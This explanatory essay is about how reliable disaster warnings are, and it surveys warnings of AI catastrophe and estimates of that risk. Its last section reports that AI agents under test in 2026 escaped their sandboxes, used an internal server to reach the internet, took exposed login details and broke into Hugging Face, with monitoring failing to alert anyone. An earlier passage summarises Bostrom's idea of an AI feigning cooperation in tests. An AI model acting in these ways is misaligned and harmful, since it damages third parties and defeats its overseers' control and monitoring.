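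Suppose engineers issue warnings about 1,000 of a country's 10,000 dams. Twenty dams fail, including 18 that had a warning. Warnings then preceded 90% of the failures (18 ÷ 20), a share known in signal detection theory as the hit rate, but only 1.8% of the warnings came true (18 ÷ 1,000). A journalist who investigates the 20 failures will find an ignored warning almost every time, while an official who receives the 1,000 warnings will see no failure after 982 of them.

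To decide whether to act on the warnings, the official also needs to know how often dams fail without a warning. Here, 2 of the 9,000 dams without warnings failed, or 0.02%, so a dam with a warning was 81 times as likely to fail. The official should inspect the 1,000 dams with warnings first, even though 98% of the warnings are wrong.

Warnings that prevent a disaster make the count harder, because they look like false alarms. If repairs to 12 of the 1,000 dams prevented 12 more failures, the engineers were right 30 times, not 18. Warnings found after a disaster, like the missed chances on Zegart's list, are nearly all ones that people ignored or acted on too weakly.

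Real counts also depend on what qualifies as a warning. If that includes any remark that a serious flood is possible, almost every flood had a warning, and almost every warning was followed by years without a flood. Nobody keeps a general register of warnings, and people soon forget most of those that no disaster follows. Researchers have therefore usually started from lists of disasters.

### Counting back from disasters

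Barry Turner, a British sociologist, made an early attempt to study this question systematically. *Barry Turner*, an article about his work, reprints the summary of a 1976 paper in which he compared the public inquiries into three disasters. One was at Aberfan in Wales, where a coal waste tip slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966, killing 144 people. A local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school three years earlier. Turner's 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*, extended the analysis to official reports on British accidents over 11 years.

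Turner found that disasters tend to have an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about safety build up and nobody responds. He listed common reasons, including rigid beliefs, a smaller problem that distracts attention from a larger one, and a habit of dismissing complaints from outsiders. Only the last clearly involves an explicit warning. In many of his examples, people had not noticed the danger or had misunderstood it, so those cases belong in the top row of the table of four failures. He was also looking for a common sequence of events, rather than measuring how often warnings were ignored. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, later objected that accident investigations "examine only systems that failed". Turner's sample would have left out any factory where people held the same rigid beliefs but no accident occurred.

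Michael Quinlan, an Australian professor who studies workplace safety, used a similar method on mines, reviewing official investigations into 23 fatal incidents in five countries between 1992 and 2011. In *Disasters in high hazard workplaces are 'predictable and preventable'*, Quinlan (2015) describes ten recurring causes. Failure to heed warning signs was among the most common, though he gives no figure. In *Learning from the past*, Quinlan (2016) adds that more thorough investigations found more of these causes, and that most investigators seldom explored whether workers had raised concerns. Counts based on official reports may therefore miss many warnings.

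Jenke, Boylan and colleagues (2021), in *Fatality risk management*, come closest to an unselected sample. They checked all 71 deaths in Western Australia's register of mining fatalities from 2000 to 2018 for Quinlan's ten causes. In 39% they found that someone had ignored a prior warning or a cause for alarm. The figure could be too low, because the register's entries are brief and 15% contained no information about any of the ten causes. It could also overstate how often explicit warnings were ignored, since a cause for alarm may be an earlier rockfall that nobody mentioned to a manager. Only 1% of the entries recorded that workers or others had expressed concern beforehand. A death in a mine is also a much smaller event than the disasters that usually attract public inquiries.

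The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's two volumes of histories of health and environmental hazards, such as lead in petrol and mercury poisoning. The 2001 volume had 14 case studies, and the second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added 20, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*. Every case in the 2001 volume was an ignored warning because of how the editors worked. They and their advisers chose the topics, and *Twelve late lessons*, the volume's closing chapter, explains that they first asked each author when the first credible scientific warning had come. The histories are good evidence of how long people can ignore a warning, even one that the agency describes as "loud and late", but not of how often they do.

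*Warnings*, a 2017 book by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, has the same limitation, since all seven of its past cases are disasters that someone had foreseen. The blog Bayesian Investor (2018) complained that only small parts of the book try to explain how to recognise the valuable warnings.

### Counting forward from warnings

The 2001 volume contained no false alarms. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* drew on a literature search and expert interviews to collect 88 cases that critics had called false alarms or overregulation. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third scientists had not settled the question. Only four met the paper's definition of a false alarm: the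 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight.

A striking number of the alarms were real, given that the list was compiled largely from critics' books. But the count of four false alarms depends on a strict definition. A case counted only if a government had regulated the supposed risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism did not count because no government restricted the vaccine, even though the claim was false and British vaccination rates fell after it. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. Their evidence cannot support this, because they compare a strict count of false alarms with ignored warnings that editors had deliberately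 collected.

Allan Mazur, a sociologist and engineer, had a better sample for this purpose. He took 31 public controversies about health threats between 1948 and 1971 from a list another researcher published in 1977, and asked what scientists had concluded a generation later. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*, 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a campaign group. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was right.

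Mazur's figure covers only warnings that had already caused a public argument, so it leaves out the many that nobody reported. A reviewer quoted on the publisher's page for Mazur's book pointed out that no comparable study exists of true warnings that got neither attention nor publicity. Mazur's figure also counts a warning as "valid" if the hazard was real, even if no disaster followed.

*Saving Human Lives* (2014) describes a study of news reports before every war between states since 1902, using a dataset that also includes quiet periods. Reports of tension tended to rise well before a war, sometimes more than a year ahead, and researchers could use them to predict a war within the next few months with "up to 85% confidence". If this means that the method is right 85% of the time both before wars and in peacetime, and a war follows 1% of the periods it examines, then only about 5% of its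 alarms would be right. The news reports are evidence of tension rather than explicit warnings, so the study shows that wars rarely start without earlier signs, but not that leaders ignored people who predicted them.

### Four disasters and their warnings

Individual cases show that "warning" can mean many things. In the 1980s, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, worried that hot gas could escape past the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. In July 1985 one of them, Roger Boisjoly, wrote to the company's vice-president for engineering that a failure could cost lives. On the evening of January 27, 1986, with freezing temperatures forecast overnight, the engineers advised NASA's booster managers not to launch below 53°F. The managers challenged them, and Thiokol's executives withdrew the advice. *Challenger* took off the next morning at about 36°F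 and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. The NASA officials who gave final approval had not heard about the engineers' advice.

The engineers' case looked weaker than it was because the discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damaged seals. There had been damage at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission on the accident later included the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights below 65°F but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Studying warnings only through disasters similarly leaves out the warnings that no disaster followed.

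Warnings before the 2008 financial crisis were much less exact. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that financial managers had incentives to take risks that rarely went wrong but could be disastrous. He also warned that banks might stop lending to one another. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the argument largely misguided. Rajan gave no date and did not single out American mortgages. Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, was more specific about mortgages. In about 2000 he privately proposed that the Fed send examiners to check on firms making risky home loans, but its chairman, Alan Greenspan, opposed the idea. The Fed adopted stricter rules for such loans in July 2008, after the market for them had collapsed.

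New Orleans had both strategic and tactical warning of Hurricane Katrina. In July 2004, federal, state and local officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary hurricane that sent water over the city's levees, and planners estimated that it could kill more than 60,000 people. They had not finished the plans from that exercise when Katrina formed in 2005. On August 27, the director of the National Hurricane Center called Louisiana's governor and the mayor of New Orleans to make sure they understood the danger. The next morning, less than a day before the storm arrived, the mayor ordered everyone to leave. More than a million people left the region, but tens of thousands stayed in the city, many of them without cars, and the storm killed more than a thousand people. Officials had mostly expected water to flow over the levees, but several floodwalls collapsed before the water reached the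 top.

TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had produced the warning itself. In 2002 a Japanese government panel put the chance of a major tsunami-causing earthquake off the country's Pacific coast at about 20% in 30 years. In 2008 TEPCO engineers used the panel's assessment to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, whose defences were built for about 6 metres. Managers asked an engineering society to study the question further and did not raise the defences. They reported the figure to the nuclear regulator on March 7, 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of roughly 15 metres flooded the plant and knocked out its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

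Japanese judges have disagreed about how seriously TEPCO's managers should have taken this warning. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen in damages. In 2025 a higher court overturned the order, finding that they could not have foreseen the disaster. The earthquake was far stronger than the one the panel had considered, so the calculation came close partly by luck, which makes the later judgment easier to understand.

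### Warnings that people heeded, and warnings that were wrong

Collections of ignored warnings leave out warnings that governments heeded, such as the one about the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere and let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. The United States banned most sprays containing them in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, where nobody had predicted one. Two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases under the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Most governments waited 13 years after the first warning and acted only after seeing damage.

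The year-2000 bug is harder to classify, because it could count as either a successful warning or largely a false alarm. Programmers warned that software storing years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and there were few serious failures. But some countries that had prepared much less also had few failures, so people still argue about how much of the work was necessary.

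The 1976 warning of a swine flu epidemic rested on good reasons, but the epidemic never came. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain that resembled the influenza of 1918, and one died. Hansen and Tickner recount that every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population and set aside $135 million for vaccines. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when the government stopped the programme after reports that some of them had developed a rare paralysing illness.

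There was a reasonable case for acting on this warning. The influenza pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth spending $135 million if the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%, leaving aside harm from the vaccine. The mistake was more in the choice of response. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of a pandemic were clearer. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues discussed this during a break and rejected it, because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill.

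In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, partly because farmers in Asia planted new high-yield varieties of wheat and rice. Plant breeders had developed these varieties before the book came out, so it deserves little credit for them, even if warnings encouraged such efforts.

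The table shows how specific these warnings were. "Yes" means the warners named the point, even if they were wrong about it.

| Warning | Kind of event | Mechanism | Place | Time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* engineers, January 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Overruled, then disaster |
| Rajan, 2005 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Dismissed, then disaster |
| New Orleans exercise, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Plans unfinished, then disaster |
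| Hurricane forecasters, August 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Late evacuation, then disaster |
| TEPCO's engineers, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Further study, then disaster |
| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Action, limited damage |
| Year-2000 programmers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Repairs, few failures |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vaccination, no epidemic |
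| Ehrlich, 1968 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No famine on that scale |

All four disasters followed a warning that named the kind of event, but only *Challenger* and Katrina followed one that also named the mechanism, place and time. Requiring that detail cuts the share of disasters with a warning from 100% to 50%. The two mistaken warnings were at least as specific as most of the correct ones, so a detailed warning can still be wrong, though it is easier to act on and to check afterwards.

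### How hindsight inflates the count

Anyone judging today whether an old memo was a clear warning already knows what happened next. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted as Fischhoff 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how this kind of knowledge affects people's judgment. He later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced the work.

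In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure conflict, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. For three out of four of the groups told an outcome, this sentence was false. Students who were not told an outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, compared with 57.2% among those who read that the British had won. They gave the Gurkhas a 21.3% chance, compared with 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

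Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using two historical events and two clinical cases. Learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and roughly doubled its odds. The increase tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, as disasters usually do. Learning the outcome also changed which facts the students thought mattered. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to the statement that British officers had learned caution after defeats.

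In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and overestimated by 8.7 points. This third task resembles that of an official inquiry, which has to judge what a reasonable person would have concluded at the time. If knowing the outcome doubles the estimated odds, an investigator who would have put the chance of disaster at 10% beforehand would put it at about 18% afterwards from the same file (odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9).

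The evidence for these experiments is good but mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a database of repeated studies, lists three attempts to replicate the paper. A 2021 attempt with 890 participants repeated the second experiment and found a moderately large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, did not find the effect.

If the effect is real, telling researchers to disregard the outcome will not remove the effect from their counts. Researchers could instead collect memos from projects that ended in disaster and from similar projects that did not, delete whatever reveals the outcome, and ask readers to mark which memos are clear warnings. Jenke and colleagues could not do this, because every entry they read described a death.

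### The range the evidence allows

Estimates of the share of disasters that followed an ignored warning range from 39% in the mining register to 100% in the 2001 *Late lessons* volume. The mining figure may be too low because the register's entries are so brief, while the editors' choice of cases guaranteed the *Late lessons* figure. If general warnings count, the true share for major disasters is probably above half, because investigators of large failures find such warnings so often. There is no good estimate for warnings that name the mechanism, place and time, and the share could be well below half.

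The share of warnings that come true varies far more. It was about 58% for Mazur's controversies, but those had already attracted public attention. For raw reports of terrorist threats it is probably well under 1%. Clarke estimated that there were tens of thousands of such warnings before September 11, and if even 1% had been right, there would have been hundreds of attacks. Someone judging a new warning should start from the share of similar warnings that came true, which may lie anywhere in this range. The share of past disasters that had a warning is the wrong starting point, even if it is as high as 90%.

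## Warnings about AI catastrophe up to 2025

Before researchers adopted the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, people were already warning that machines might escape human control. Over the next 70 years, these warnings became far more detailed about the harm and how it might happen. Few included a date, and the people who estimated the probability of harm disagreed enormously.

### From Turing to Bostrom

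In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told BBC listeners that if machines could think, they might think better than people. He suggested that people might keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He called the danger remote, but said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come "within the next millennium". In another talk from about that time he said, without explaining why, that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

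Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine carries out the purpose people put into it, which may differ from what they really want, and that it may act too fast for them to stop it. In 1965 I.J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his forecast, unlike Wiener's warning, had a date it could be checked against.

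In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these ideas into a longer argument. He argued that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. It might cooperate while it was weak to gain trust, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his explanation of how this could lead to extinction, which is that people are made of useful resources and depend on many more.

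Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when they expected human-level AI, though Bostrom did not predict a date himself. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. The experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result for humanity at about one in three.

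### The statements of 2023 and 2025

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement with hundreds of signatures. The signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They named the harm but no mechanism, date, probability or remedy, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about all four to sign.

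Like Britain in 1941, the companies stood to gain if their warnings were believed, because saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. But Hinton had just left Google to speak freely. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put it at 10% to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

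The first full International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, came out in January 2025. It described many ways AI could cause harm, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control. It gave no probability for loss of control and reported that experts disagreed widely about it.

Two warnings later that year were more specific. In April a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a company automates its own AI research. In one of its two endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. They presented the scenario as plausible, not as a firm prediction. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that training gives an AI goals that nobody chose, and that a superintelligent AI would pursue such goals at humanity's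 expense. They gave no date, claiming that the outcome is easier to predict than the timing.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed an open letter urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must not cross. In October, thousands signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The heads of AI companies who had signed a warning in 2023 did not sign the October letter, and the prohibition would have stopped what their companies were building.

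| Warning | Harm | Mechanism | Date of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Machines take control | None | Within a thousand years |
| Wiener, 1960 | Machines do what nobody wanted | Wrong purpose, high speed | None |
| Good, 1965 | Machines escape control | Machines that design better ones | Such a machine by 2000 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Extinction | Pursuit of resources, feigned cooperation | None |
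| One-sentence statement, 2023 | Extinction | None | None |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Many, including loss of control | Several | None |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Extinction, in one ending | Automated AI research | 2030 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Extinction | Goals that nobody chose | None |

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. In October 2017 he argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would ever make it easy to act on warnings like these. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors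 who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time.

The experimenters also tested eight groups of three real students, and in five of them nobody reported the smoke. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone (75%), someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25^3), not 38%. Each student tried to look calm while checking the others, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

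A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that there would be evidence of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but never a shared signal like a fire alarm.

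Even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. AI researchers judge how far they have to go by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. People can also dispute how much progress any milestone shows. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

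A panel of leading researchers had agreed that AGI was far off when Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One chose Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems scored 50% to 60% on them, and the researcher doubted that they would reach 80% or 90% in that time. Systems passed 90% in 2019, so the forecast was probably right, but only by months.

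In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that people leave when an alarm sounds partly because schools drill them to. If so, governments could choose a trigger for AI in advance and practise responding to it. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, proposed something similar in 2020. His "canaries" were milestones such as self-driving cars and AI doctors, and he thought there would be ample time to act after one was reached. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the plan fails without that time. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities by 2025, yet people could still dispute whether the self-driving milestone had been reached, so an agreed trigger would need a much more exact definition.

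### What happened after the essay

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 came closest to an alarm. In March 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Yudkowsky had predicted that the heads of major research groups would go on calling such fears foolish. Some did, but three of the most important signed the statement that May. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The expected date for human-level AI was 13 to 48 years earlier than in the previous survey 14 months before, depending on how the question was worded.

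The companies did not pause, and researchers did not agree that they should. In Grace's survey, 35% thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% chose the current speed.

A more recent survey shows little sign of sudden alarm either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of experts questioned in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. On a ten-level scale of how much technologies change society, the average impact they expected from AI by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and thought this agreement, if it came, would most likely come around 2050.

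Yudkowsky was therefore right that no event before 2026 would produce agreement about when AGI was coming or what to do about it. He was too pessimistic about embarrassment, because worrying about AI became respectable in 2023. This casts doubt on his explanation, since removing much of the fear of looking foolish should have led to more action if that fear had been the main obstacle. People still disagreed about the danger, and competition continued. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that a developer who slows down bears the losses alone, while society as a whole benefits.

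### Clarke and Eddy's test

In *Warnings*, published a few months before Yudkowsky's essay, Clarke and Eddy tried to work out which warnings deserve attention. They call people who correctly warn of a disaster but are ignored "Cassandras", after the prophet in Greek myth. They studied seven past cases: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the rise of ISIS, Fukushima, Bernard Madoff's fraud, a mine explosion in West Virginia and the 2008 financial crisis. They used these cases to derive a "Cassandra Coefficient", which scores the threat, the audience, the warner and the critics. They then applied it to seven current warnings: AI, pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, insecure internet-connected devices, asteroids and gene editing.

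Clarke and Eddy nearly left AI off their list. Clarke recalls telling Eddy that it was not a problem because anyone could unplug a computer. Eddy changed Clarke's mind by naming people who were worried, including Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. None of them was an AI expert, so AI made the list because famous people were worried about it, although the list was supposed to depend on expertise. Clarke and Eddy then looked for an expert and settled on Yudkowsky.

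The table applies the test to AI, mostly using what Clarke and Eddy wrote and said about the case.

| What the test scores | What counts towards a high score | AI in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | It has never happened and sounds outlandish, but a response exists | People knew it from films; Yudkowsky proposed building ethics into AI from the start |
| The audience | Nobody is clearly responsible, and leaders settle for half-measures | No international body could track every project, and many people preferred to wait |
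| The warner | An expert with data and a sense of personal duty | Yudkowsky had given his career to the subject, but nobody could have data on superintelligence |
| The critics | They have a stake in the matter or say that now is not the time | Companies stood to gain from AI, and many researchers thought the danger far off |

The AI warning does well on every criterion except data. The exception matters because Clarke told an MIT audience that a warner had to be a recognised expert and "data-driven", according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. Yudkowsky also could not say when the danger would arrive. In a 2017 GeekWire article, Clarke and Eddy quote him as saying that superintelligence could be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody knew. Clarke said leaders should listen to all seven current warnings and have the theories and data examined, even when the warnings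 came from a minority of experts. He went further in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, calling such experts "very likely to be right".

The test cannot support that stronger claim. Bayesian Investor tried it on the Madoff fraud, one of the cases used to develop it, and concluded that the test would have given those warnings fairly low priority. For other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda in the 1990s, the result was only a firm "maybe". The seven past warnings behind the test had all proved right, and many of the features it looks for may be common to ignored warnings in general, since cranks also predict unprecedented events, sound outlandish and meet resistance.

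Suppose 80% of ignored warnings that prove right score highly on the book's test, as do 60% of those that prove wrong. A high score then multiplies the odds that a warning is right by 1.33, which raises a 1% chance to 1.3%. The book offers evidence only about how often warnings that prove right score highly. One of its current warnings, about pandemics, came true within three years, but so many official bodies had given the same warning that this is weak evidence for the test.

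The book also overstates how much experts agreed with Yudkowsky. Bayesian Investor quotes it as claiming that most experts expected an "intelligence explosion", the runaway improvement that Good had described, by 2040. Six years later, the median researcher in Grace's survey thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct, and gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after matching them.

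### How far the experts disagree

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, published estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). People who publish such numbers tend to have strong views, so surveys and forecasting tournaments are better evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* covers a later project in which 22 people discussed their disagreements about AI. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute questioned its panel in May and June of that year about the worst outcomes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers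 at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland questioned experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasons between rounds.

| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
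| Concerned participants in the later project | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical participants in the later project | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if rapid |
| MIT and Queensland experts, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% |

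The last figure is an average, and it looks alarming partly because of how catastrophe is defined, for example as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so a financial disaster could qualify without threatening humanity. Assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic precautions, the experts lowered their estimate to about 12%. Some of the experts had volunteered, and each rated only risks in their own field, which may have raised the figures. They disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were.

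Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Some of Grace's respondents gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Others gave a median chance of 10% that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public gave risks about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. A researcher at the institute thought the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, but nobody had measured it.

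Still, much of the disagreement is real. In the later project, the two sides' estimates differed by a factor of more than 160. In the tournament, few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. The tournament's experts may also have been unusually worried, since 42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously.

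The forecasters' track records do not show which group is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the first 38 answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' confidence about AI. But across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters did not tend toward any particular view of the long-term risks.

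In 2026 superforecasters gave a median 70% chance of a smaller disaster, meaning an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts' median was 62%. The two groups disagree mainly about whether such harm could escalate enough to end civilisation.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for doubt in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and laws change slowly and people will want proof that a system is reliable before trusting it with more.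 An AI would then have few chances to seize power suddenly. They also distrust estimates of the probability of extinction, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate them from.

This argument concerns how fast people put AI to use, not how capable it becomes, so the surprises on mathematics tests do not refute it. The argument is weaker where people can use AI without waiting for permission. An AI company can use its newest model in its own research immediately, and a criminal can use a model without proving that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, and they recommend resilience over trying to keep the technology in a few hands.

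By the end of 2025, before the more serious AI incidents of 2026, governments had had strategic warning for years. But they had no agreed probability, and a minister could reach opposite decisions by choosing different advisers. A precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent is worthwhile at the tournament experts' estimate of 3%, but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. A precaution that costs 0.1% of the loss is worthwhile at either estimate.

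## The AI incidents of 2026 as warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The incident was a warning shot because it did limited damage but showed that a far worse incident was possible. It is unusually well documented, since both companies and a team of outside investigators published accounts of it.

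### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running commands on a computer. OpenAI was giving agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents worked in separate "sandboxes", which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

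Agents that got stuck began leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant for installing software. They also used that server to reach the internet, where they found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between July 11 and 13, they got into Hugging Face's own servers and copied some private data and code.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system but does not identify the model. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert about OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation, and on July 20 staff found that their agents had collected some of the login details that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack. OpenAI had taken nine days to learn what its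 agents had done, and it announced its responsibility on July 21. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

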